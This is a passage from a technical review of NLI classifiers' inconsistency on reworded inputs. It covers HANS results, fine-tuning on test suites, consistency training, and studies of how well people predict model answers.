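| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |
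| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. / The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the first three rows, the training data didn't determine the answer. Training adjusts the weights until small changes no longer reduce the error on MNLI, and it can stop at many different settings that work equally well on MNLI pairs. The researchers think that chance determines which one a copy reaches. Chance can't explain the last two rows, where every copy failed. Something all copies shared, either MNLI or the pretrained weights, pushed them towards the same wrong answer.

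Chance also affected ordinary MNLI pairs. On average, two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the development set. All hundred copies were right on 6,526 of its 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. On the other 28%, whether the answer was right depended on the copy. Rewording changed 9.5% of the large BERT's answers in Verma and colleagues' test. The datasets and models differ, but the similar rates suggest that models score two labels almost equally on many pairs, so any small change can switch the answer.

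### Do the copies fall into separate groups?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same hundred copies by blending their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two copies, the blend is

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

with α going from 0 to 1. If the error on MNLI stays low for every α, the two copies have found closely related solutions. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

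The researchers grouped the copies by the size of these barriers, without using any HANS results, and found two clusters. Copies in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure, but this also made them more likely to accept any complete clause of the premise as true. A copy's cluster helped predict its accuracy on the overlap pairs in HANS.

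Copies near the boundary between the two groups behaved in an intermediate way, and even the best copy rejected only 55% of the false overlap hypotheses, so it is too simple to say that one group reasons and the other doesn't. The best copy did accept at least 93% of the true overlap hypotheses, which means it must have taken some account of word order.

More training may not move a model from one group to the other. In a parallel experiment on recognising duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary sometimes moved into the other cluster, while those near the centre of a cluster moved further into it.

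The groups differ mainly in their last layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten copies that did best on the overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed until more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy. It then dropped considerably, but only when one copy was from the best ten and the other from the worst ten. The experiment left out the copies in between, so it can't show whether they also form two groups.

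### Inside a single model

Variation between copies doesn't by itself explain why one model handles some constructions and not others. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the reason inside one BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. They removed different sets of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, while keeping its outputs on MNLI as close as possible to the original model's.

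Twelve networks made by removing half of the full model's components scored within three points of it on MNLI, but they differed in which kinds of false hypotheses they rejected on HANS. One rejected 41.4% of those that swapped subject and object but only 18.0% of those that repeated a clause after "if". Another rejected 19.5% and 50.2%, respectively. With 70% of the components removed, the networks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but rejected almost none of the false hypotheses on HANS.

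Bhaskar and colleagues found that all the reduced networks had nine heads in common. At least four of these mainly linked words that appear in both sentences. The nine heads were in place before the model began to do better on HANS, and removing them from the full model made its HANS results much worse. The model seems to learn word overlap early and then add corrections that depend on it, rather than learn a complete shortcut and a complete, better method in separate parts that compete during training. If each correction covers only some constructions, we would expect uneven performance.

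Research on the internal causes of wording sensitivity has since moved to language models that generate text, and to tasks other than NLI. A common method is activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two wordings, copy some internal activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) applies this to Hindi and Malayalam mathematics problems whose parts have been reordered, to see which words and layers matter for restoring the right answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on questions about medical images. That study counts two questions as paraphrases if an automatic similarity score exceeds 0.95, which does not guarantee that they mean the same thing.

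A small experiment on counting shows how hard it can be to find one internal cause. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes giving Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, the same counting task in five wordings. The correct answer was 10. The researchers also estimated which number the model's internal state represented just before a late layer:

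| Wording of the instruction | Number before the late layer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |

With the original wording, the model had the right number internally but gave a wrong answer, while with "tally" it had the wrong number internally but gave the right answer. The researchers could not identify a single mechanism that distinguished the wordings. The result comes from only one task and one small model, but it suggests that different wordings can cause errors in different ways.

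### When the test is at fault

Some changed answers are correct because the rewording changed the meaning. Verma and colleagues removed doubtful examples by hand. If they had kept them, those examples could have made up at most 37% of RoBERTa's changed answers. A similar share of GPT-4.1's mismatches disappeared under Faghih and colleagues' stricter filter. Faulty paraphrases can therefore noticeably inflate measured inconsistency, but most of the inconsistency in these two tests remained after careful checking.

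Disputed labels are a separate problem. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 MNLI development pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They screened the new annotators with pairs that had a clear answer, so carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. The new majority differed from the official label on 31.8% of these pairs, or 5.1% of the whole development set. For SNLI, the figures were 25.0% and 3.8%. The whole-set percentages are minimums, because the researchers did not relabel pairs on which four or five annotators had agreed.

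One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of 100 new annotators chose neutral. They split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on another pair, about whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

A wrong official label lowers a model's measured accuracy, but it can't make the model change its answer between two wordings. Disagreement among people about the right label could do so indirectly. If people are split over a pair, a slight change of wording may reasonably change which answer most of them choose, and conflicting labels on similar training pairs may lead a model to give different labels similar probabilities. Nie and colleagues found that models were almost always right where people agreed and barely better than chance where they disagreed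 most.

The 1,599 contested pairs make up about 16% of the MNLI development set. Arakelyan and colleagues found an average fooling rate on MNLI of 12.9% of correctly answered pairs. There are enough contested pairs that they could account for a large part of that rate, but checking this would require sorting the fooled pairs by how much people agree on them.

Human disagreement explains much less on examples built from templates. It matters for implicatures because two labels are defensible, but no reasonable reader disputes which of two people was born first if the premise gives the years. People do find HANS harder than MNLI, and crowd workers got only 76% of a sample right, compared with 97% for three linguists. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on hypotheses that followed from the premise (75%) and those that didn't (77%), while BERT averaged 97% on the first group and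 12% on the second.

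## Does training on test examples teach the skill?

When a classifier fails a behavioural test, training it on some examples from that test usually raises its score to a good level, and a few hundred or a few thousand are often enough. How much of the improvement carries over to new examples of the same skill depends on how they differ from the training examples. In the experiments below, BERT had little trouble with new verbs but did have trouble with new numbers, and classifiers often improved little or not at all on capabilities left out of the training.

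### A small dose of the failed test

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know what to conclude when a model fails a test. The model may be unable to learn the skill, or its training data may never have required it. To separate these explanations, they trained the model a little further on examples from the failed test. They then measured its accuracy on fresh examples from that test and on the ordinary test set, and distinguished three outcomes:

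| Failed test | Ordinary test set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy recovers | No change | The original training data lacked such examples |
| No change | No change | The model has a weakness |
| Any result | Accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because they contain different accidental clues |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tested this with two older networks that had been trained on MNLI: ESIM and a simpler one called decomposable attention. It trained them further on examples from five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. On the tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, ESIM regained over 90% of its lost accuracy after only 100 examples, compared with the roughly 390,000 in MNLI.

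Further training hardly helped with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter. It also didn't help with premises lengthened by repeating "and true is true" five times, although ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on those examples before the further training.

A test of numerical reasoning produced the third outcome. ESIM recovered fully after 100 examples and the simpler network after 750, but both became much less accurate on MNLI. It is hard to believe that a network learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found a better explanation. Three rules label 82% of this test correctly without using any of the numbers:

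1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

Recovery on the "and false is not true" test is also weak evidence that the network has learned a skill. It only has to learn to ignore those five words at the end of the hypothesis, which need not improve how it handles "not" elsewhere.

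The third outcome also occurs with transformers. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes training RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples from an NLI task in which the premise is a table. The change in the examples hurt the model's performance, and the researchers suspect that the model relied on accidental clues that held in one set of examples but not the other.

### "More than" and "less than"

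If a model's score recovers after training on test examples, the model may have learned the skill or only the quirks of that test. To tell which, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, made the training and test examples differ in one chosen way. They used the smaller BERT model, fine-tuned on MNLI.

The numerical reasoning examples came from 30 MNLI sentences that were turned into templates. Crowd workers filled the slots, and hypotheses were generated by changing the number and the phrase in front of it. One premise was "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years." It entails that the marriage lasted more than 2 years, contradicts the claim that it lasted less than 5 years, and is neutral on whether it lasted 8 years.

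BERT initially got 39.8% of such pairs right, and only 1.7% of the neutral ones. After 10,000 training examples it seemed to have learned the task, and after 100,000 its accuracy was nearly perfect, even though the test used different templates. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5 points. Without that loss, the results would suggest, by Liu and colleagues' method, that MNLI simply lacked such examples.

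Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples and seemed to have stopped improving. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were similar to those for 200 to 299.

A score below 70% may not show partial success, because a model could get most of the way there without comparing any numbers. Each sentence has "more than", "less than" or neither before its number, which makes nine combinations. If both sentences give exact and different numbers, the answer is always "contradiction". In the other eight combinations, the answer depends on which number is larger. A model that knew what the phrases meant but guessed which number was larger would be right in all cases of the first kind and half of the rest,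 which is 5/9, or about 56%, if all nine combinations are equally common. It could do better if some labels were more common than others.

The researchers suspect that BERT mostly memorised which number is larger in each particular pair. This is plausible because there are only 190 pairs of numbers between 30 and 49, so BERT would have seen each pair about a hundred times in 20,000 examples. ESIM similarly depended on familiar word pairs, such as two colours.

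Rozen and colleagues may go too far in concluding that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. Their earlier experiment used numbers from 2 to 999, which form almost 500,000 pairs. If the numbers were spread evenly, 100,000 training examples could have covered at most about a fifth of the pairs, yet BERT's accuracy was nearly perfect. Training on a wide range may therefore teach BERT to compare numbers within that range, while training on twenty numbers may teach it little more than a list.

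### "Lend us their bases"

The other skill in this study was recognising that "lend us their air bases" means the same as "lend their air bases to us". For example, a premise might be that the allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land, which entails that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy. The researchers labelled the hypothesis that the allies "have promised to lend Italy" a contradiction, because it means that the allies would lend Italy itself.

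Before any extra training, BERT was right on 99.9% of the entailments and 2.3% of the contradictions. A model that relied on word overlap would show this pattern, because almost every word in the hypotheses also appears in the premise. Training on 4,000 examples raised BERT's accuracy on contradictions to about 90% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by about two points.

BERT did about as well with verbs that hadn't appeared in the extra training as with those that had, as long as the rest of the template stayed the same. Sentence structure mattered more. The researchers sorted their templates into simple ones, with fewer than 16 words and the verb near the top of the sentence's grammatical structure, and complex ones, with more than 25 words and the verb deep within that structure. BERT did well on simple sentences whichever kind it had trained on, but it did worse on complex sentences if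 it had trained only on simple ones.

For "more than" and "less than", by contrast, sentence complexity made a difference of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 training examples, while a new range of numbers caused a large drop. A tester who varied only the sentence structure would therefore have concluded that BERT had learned to compare numbers. Varying only the verbs would have missed its trouble with long sentences.

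### Leaving out a whole capability

Tarunesh and colleagues ran similar experiments on the 17 capabilities in LoNLI. They trained RoBERTa-large, already fine-tuned on MNLI, on 1% of the suite, or about ten examples per template. It then scored 100% on every capability except implicature, quantifiers, numerical reasoning and taxonomic reasoning. RoBERTa without the MNLI training did very badly after training on 1% of the suite but came close to 100% after 2%.

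These scores are weak evidence of reasoning. The researchers sampled training examples from across each capability, so the test examples came from largely the same templates. All examples from one template have the same label, so a model can get them right by recognising the template and remembering its label. Implicature is an understandable exception, because some of its templates have two defensible labels. After training, RoBERTa followed the logical reading somewhat more consistently.

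In a harder test, the researchers trained the models on sixteen capabilities and tested them on the one left out. The RoBERTa model with MNLI training averaged 70.5% accuracy on the missing capability, and the one without averaged 64.8%. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 20.7 and 16.6 points. When the researchers left out Boolean reasoning ("and", "or", "respectively"), both models scored 57% on it and about 99% on the rest. The suite has few neutral examples, so choosing at random between entailment and contradiction would be right nearly half the time.

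The 70.5% is only slightly higher than the roughly two thirds of the suite that the same model got right before training on any of it. The comparison is rough because the two averages weight the capabilities differently, but it suggests that training on around 200,000 examples of other capabilities added only a few points on the one left out.

Even small gains may not reflect better reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers trained RoBERTa on one capability at a time and tested it on the others. Training on other capabilities raised its numerical score by an average of 12.9 points and its spatial score by an average of 10.4, although those templates contained hardly any relevant information. They conclude that the model picked up accidental patterns. The shortage of neutral examples could be one such pattern. A model that learns to answer "neutral" less often will gain on much of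 the suite without getting better at arithmetic or directions.

Training on other researchers' datasets for the same skills often lowered accuracy. CLCD is a set of artificial logic problems about words such as "and", "all" and "taller than", meant to exercise Boolean reasoning, quantifiers and comparisons. After further training on it, RoBERTa's accuracy on LoNLI fell by 9.7 points for Boolean reasoning, 13.2 for quantifiers and 11.9 for comparisons. Further training on Adversarial NLI alone lowered its score by 6 to 25 points on all eight capabilities for which the researchers published the changes. But the earlier copy of RoBERTa that had trained on Adversarial NLI together with MNLI and two other datasets did slightly better than the ordinary one. This suggests that new examples do less damage when a model keeps training on the old ones.

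### Mixing in ordinary examples

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested this on tasks other than NLI. They trained BERT models on the original CheckList suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate question detection and reading comprehension. Each suite groups expected behaviours, such as "negating a positive sentence makes it negative", into classes such as negation. They held out from training single behaviours, whole classes, or one of the three types of test (minimum functionality, invariance and directional expectation).

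They combined the average pass rate on the suite with the score on the ordinary test set, using the harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × pass rate × ordinary score / (pass rate + ordinary score)

The combined score is high only if both of the scores it combines are high. The table gives this score for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary and suite examples.

| Tests used for the pass rate | Tone | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
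|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no training on the suite | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Behaviours seen in training | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| Held-out behaviours | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Held-out classes | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |
| Held-out types of test | 71.9 | 75.3 | 62.9 |

The second row shows the result a developer would get by training on a suite and testing on fresh examples from it. For duplicate questions, the model keeps less than a quarter of the 19.6-point gain when tested on behaviours it wasn't trained on. For reading comprehension, it keeps almost none of the gain on new behaviours, and on a new class of behaviours it does worse than if it had never trained on the suite. For judging tone, by contrast, most of the gain carries over to new behaviours and over a third to new classes.

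Training on the suite alone, after the ordinary training, could sharply lower a model's score on SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension dataset. The share of answers that exactly matched the official one fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. With ordinary examples mixed in, it was 83.4%. Three of the eight versions of suite-only training that the researchers tried also kept the score above 83%, including one that changed only the model's last layer.

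The invariance tests help explain the collapse, because a model can pass all of them by always giving the same useless answer. Some of the reading models chose the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all, both on these tests and on ordinary passages. They passed the invariance tests this way and still answered the template questions almost perfectly, so their average score on the suite was high even though they had become useless for ordinary reading.

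In the tone task, a model trained on the suite without any of its labelled template examples gave one answer for almost all ordinary film reviews and a different one for almost all template sentences. It called 95.2% of the reviews negative, although only 47.3% were, and 0.3% of the template sentences negative, although 43.4% were.

Training on one behaviour can also make a model worse at a closely related one. For example, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicate questions, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. The templates are almost identical, so a model trained on only one may apply its label to the other and get every example of it wrong. The same could happen in NLI with "is married to" and "admires", where only the verb determines whether swapping the names preserves the meaning.

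### Training for equal answers

Instead of teaching a model the answers to a test, one can train it to give the same answer to different wordings. The usual method adds a penalty for disagreement. Let p and q be the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers for two paraphrases. A common penalty is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/q) + ½ Σ q log(q/p)

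The sums run over the possible answers. With two answers and natural logarithms, probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) for one wording and (0.4, 0.6) for the other give a penalty of about 0.36. The penalty is zero if both wordings get the same probabilities, even if the answer is wrong.

Used alone, this penalty therefore permits the same trick as an invariance test. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, training with only the penalty led a model to answer "yes" to every question about a set of chest X-rays, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers then added the ordinary training loss for both wordings:

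total loss = D(p, q) − log p(correct answer) − log q(correct answer)

After training on 500 pairs of paraphrases with this loss, the model changed its answer on 4.4% of 158 test questions, down from 14.6%. It got 130 questions right instead of 133. On X-rays from a different dataset, the rate of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, so a good part of the benefit carried over.

An older experiment with BERT shows the same need for a second loss. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had BERT complete statements of fact in several wordings. They trained it with a similar penalty on three kinds of fact, such as what something is named after, and tested it on 25 others. The last column counts a fact only if BERT was right and consistent. All figures are percentages.

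| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Penalty and continued word prediction | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Continued word prediction only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Penalty only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

The combined training improved consistency by 5.8 points on kinds of fact that BERT hadn't trained on. Further training on predicting words in such statements, without the penalty, produced nearly half of that improvement. But when Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the more consistent BERT for reading comprehension, it did no better than the original on paraphrased questions.

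Consistency training can also work without correct answers. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same problem with differently worded instructions. If more than half of the versions led to the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer to all of them. They also trained it to bring its predictions on versions where it was less confident closer to its predictions where it was more confident. Across 11 datasets, including some for NLI, agreement between versions rose by 11.6 points on average and the F1 score, a measure of correctness, by 8.9. However, if a model makes the same mistake on most wordings, this training will spread the mistake to the rest.

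### Teaching a model to paraphrase first

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small language models to reword a multiple-choice question, check that the same choice was still correct, and then answer. The questions covered general knowledge and mathematics. Each came in its original wording and in two paraphrases, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Choi calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averaged it over all questions, and published the negative base-2 logarithm of the result. The table converts this back to the average standard deviation in percentage points, which is easier to interpret. A lower value means the model's accuracy is more consistent across wordings.

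| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
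| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six rows. The exception was Mistral in mathematics, which became less consistent even though its accuracy rose. Llama became more consistent in mathematics but less accurate.

Llama's measured improvement probably overstates the effect of training. Choi had selected the questions because the original Llama 3.1 8B was reliable on some of their wordings but not on others, so almost any change to that model would make it look more stable on them. The other two models are a fairer test, and their gains were smaller. Part of the difference between the trained and untrained models may also come from the prompt, because only the trained models received one that asked for a paraphrase.

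### New kinds of rewording

The same two language models wrote the RoParQ paraphrases for training and testing, so the results can't show whether the training helps with unfamiliar kinds of rewording. Hejabi and colleagues trained on five or ten versions of the instructions and tested on others, and both agreement and correctness improved. But all the instructions were written for the same task, and the problems kept their original wording.

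Hejabi and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Yan and others in which the training and test examples differed more. Yan's group trained on paraphrased instructions and tested on instructions with typos, substituted words, random text at the end or paraphrases in other languages. Average accuracy was 2.5% higher than with ordinary instruction training, so a little of the benefit extended to new kinds of change.

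The closest evidence on reworded NLI hypotheses comes from Jang and colleagues, who found that training RoBERTa on extra examples with swapped words hardly helped it with paraphrases that often changed the sentence structure as well. But they only added examples, and a consistency loss, which penalizes the model for answering differently when an example is reworded, might have worked better.

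## Can people predict a model's answers from its past answers?

People are not very good at predicting a model's answers from its past answers. Inconsistency would be less of a problem if users could tell in advance which examples a model would get wrong. In a study by Tarunesh and colleagues, participants correctly predicted about half of BERT's answers. They could probably have done as well by ignoring its past answers and always predicting the correct label.

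### Template scores were little help

The researchers started with a pilot study of four final-year computer science students. They gave the students BERT's results on part of the 2021 suite and asked how accurate it would be on 25 other templates. For each template, the students distributed five points over five accuracy bands. They did this three times, with different information about BERT. These are the averages for the four students:

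| Information about BERT | Points placed on the right band | Right band got the most points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each of the three labels | 1.19 of 5 | 24% |
| Accuracy on each of 100 other templates | 1.28 of 5 | 26% |
| Accuracy on 30 related templates, with descriptions | 1.22 of 5 | 23% |
| None (guessing) | 1.00 of 5 | 20% |

Tarunesh and colleagues concluded that the scores were too much to take in, and that BERT was too inconsistent within templates for its average scores to be very informative. Knowing that BERT averages 24% on a template doesn't help much in predicting its answer to a single example if that answer depends on whether the example mentions a poet or a professor.

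In a second pilot, students saw a few individual examples with BERT's answers instead of a long list of scores, and their predictions improved. The main study therefore used examples.

### Predicting single answers

For the main study, the researchers recruited ten people who had competed in the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in solving puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Each participant predicted the label a classifier would give to each of 125 sentence pairs, five per template from 25 templates.

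Participants saw five similar pairs, with the classifier's answers, next to the new pairs. Pairs counted as similar if the classifier's last layer represented them by similar vectors. A program called LIME had highlighted the three words in each sentence that seemed to influence the answer most. LIME estimates a word's influence by deleting words and checking how the output changes.

Participants correctly predicted an average of 58.7 of BERT's 125 answers in the first round, when the similar pairs came from MNLI, and 61.4 (49%) in the second, when the pairs came from other templates in the suite. Guessing among the three labels would get about 42 right. The researchers credit the improvement to the simpler examples in the second round, and some participants said they had often answered randomly in the MNLI round. But scores varied by about 6.8 between participants, so with only ten people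 the gain of 2.7 could well be due to chance or practice.

In the second round, any two participants gave the same prediction on about 80 of the 125 pairs, but a typical participant predicted BERT's answer correctly on only 61. Participants evidently had similar but often mistaken ideas about how BERT would answer.

### Is RoBERTa more predictable than BERT?

The researchers then repeated the second round with RoBERTa and reported a "12.5% improvement" in prediction accuracy. They concluded that RoBERTa is more predictable than BERT, despite its inconsistencies.

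The paper doesn't state whether the 12.5% improvement is relative to the BERT score or in percentage points. It would mean about 69 correct predictions out of 125 if relative, or about 77 if in percentage points.

The difference matters because people can predict a more accurate model better without knowing anything about it. Someone who always gives the correct label will match the model whenever the model is right. On the whole suite, this strategy would predict 59.4% of BERT's answers and 68.2% of RoBERTa's. The table compares it with the participants' results, in per cent:

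| | BERT | RoBERTa, if the gain is relative | RoBERTa, if the gain is in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' correct predictions | 49.1 | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| Always giving the correct label | 59.4 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Difference | −10.3 | −12.9 | −6.6 |

If the gain is relative, RoBERTa's higher accuracy is enough to explain it. If the gain is in percentage points, participants gained 3.7 points more than the strategy would have, which is some evidence that RoBERTa is easier to predict.

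The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the 25 templates to cover all levels of accuracy, not at random. The correct label may therefore have matched BERT's answer only about half the time, which would still be as good as the participants' 49%.

Practice could also have helped participants predict RoBERTa's answers, since they had apparently already done two rounds with BERT. A fairer test would have half of the participants start with RoBERTa. It would also score predictions of the model's errors separately, because someone who always predicts the correct label would get all of those wrong.

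The template results are a better reason to think RoBERTa is more predictable than BERT. Its accuracy was below 20% or above 80% on 166 of the 194 templates, compared with 136 for BERT. Someone who has seen several of RoBERTa's answers on a template can therefore often guess the next one, even when the answers are wrong. But the participants saw answers on other templates, and a small change to the template could reverse RoBERTa's performance.

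### How people generalise from one answer to another

Users of a language model make similar predictions when they decide what to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its answers to other questions. They call this the human generalisation function. In an online survey, people rated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their rating. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

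For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their rating. The researchers therefore trained BERT to find pairs that would change it, and used more of those pairs in later rounds of the survey.

BERT predicted which of 492 new pairs of questions changed people's ratings with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a pair that changed people's ratings than to one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. A predictor using only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People's expectations thus follow fairly regular patterns, which depend on what the questions are about.

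People seem more likely to change their rating after a wrong answer than after a right one. On random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

A model's past answers can mislead people even when two questions are nearly identical. In one puzzle, three football players swap positions several times, and the model has to work out where one of them ends up. People who saw a correct answer to this puzzle became more confident that the model would solve a version with different starting positions. Llama-2 70B solved the first version but failed the second.

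People may judge other people better than they judge models. In a smaller survey about chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that the more confident respondents were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. The relationship was less clear for language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) likewise found that people predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than an AI model's.

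### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can give its users more wrong answers. One model can do only arithmetic. Its users realise this and ask it nothing else, so it gets every question right. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which users naturally assume it can do too. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

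The more capable model still gives twice as many right answers in this example. It is worse only if one mistake does more harm than one additional right answer does good.

To see how real models compare, the researchers combined eight models' answers with their BERT-based model of human beliefs. Let b be a person's estimated belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly. Let y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let α be how much more a mistake matters than a right answer. The score is

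score = sum of [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / sum of [y + α(1 − y)]

It is high if people expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails. A person who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). For example, α = 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and α = 99 gives 99%. These are the scores for five of the models:

| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
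|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. This is probably because a more capable model gets the first question right more often, which makes people more confident about the next question, even when the model will get it wrong.

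But the effect is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on those questions and Alpaca about 61%. These beliefs are also BERT's estimates, not survey responses about these models.

The score also doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong, because the formula divides by the highest possible total. Suppose one model fails on 20 questions out of 100 and another on 60, and people are equally confident about every question. At a high threshold, both models get nearly the same score, although the second makes three times as many mistakes. The results therefore show that people are slightly less prepared for GPT-4's mistakes than for Alpaca's, but not that relying on GPT-4 would lead to more harmful mistakes overall.

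### Easy for people, hard for a model

People can mispredict a model's answers because they assume that problems that are hard for people are also hard for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it, yet participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found hard. They also lost more confidence in it after a mistake on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem.

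In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI model, and learned after each one whether their pick had solved the problem. People did better on the easy problems (78% versus 66%), and the AI model did better on the hard ones (66% versus 23%). Even after this feedback, 34% of participants were still choosing the AI model for both kinds by the end. The share was 15% when the AI model was presented as a "black box", without a name or other human features.

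*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a 2026 experiment in which 577 people saw an AI system make errors in drawing diagrams. People used the system less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also tend to expect a model's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with accuracy that differed between the tasks. For every 10 points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4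 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified.

These habits would also lead people to mispredict the NLI classifiers' answers. RoBERTa did well on examples about whether lunch came before a class but failed on examples about who was born first.

Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, asked visitors to his website to estimate the chance that GPT-4 would answer each of 28 questions correctly. He scored them by log loss, −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), where lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The reported average loss is lower than this on only two questions, one of which asks for the capital of France. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, so visitors may still have given the actual outcome more than a 50% chance on more than two questions. The visitors were also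 self-selected, and the questions were probably chosen to surprise them.

### Predicting the answer to a reworded question

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested predictions about altered questions. They showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, and asked how it would answer a changed version. Participants then made the prediction again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

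| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
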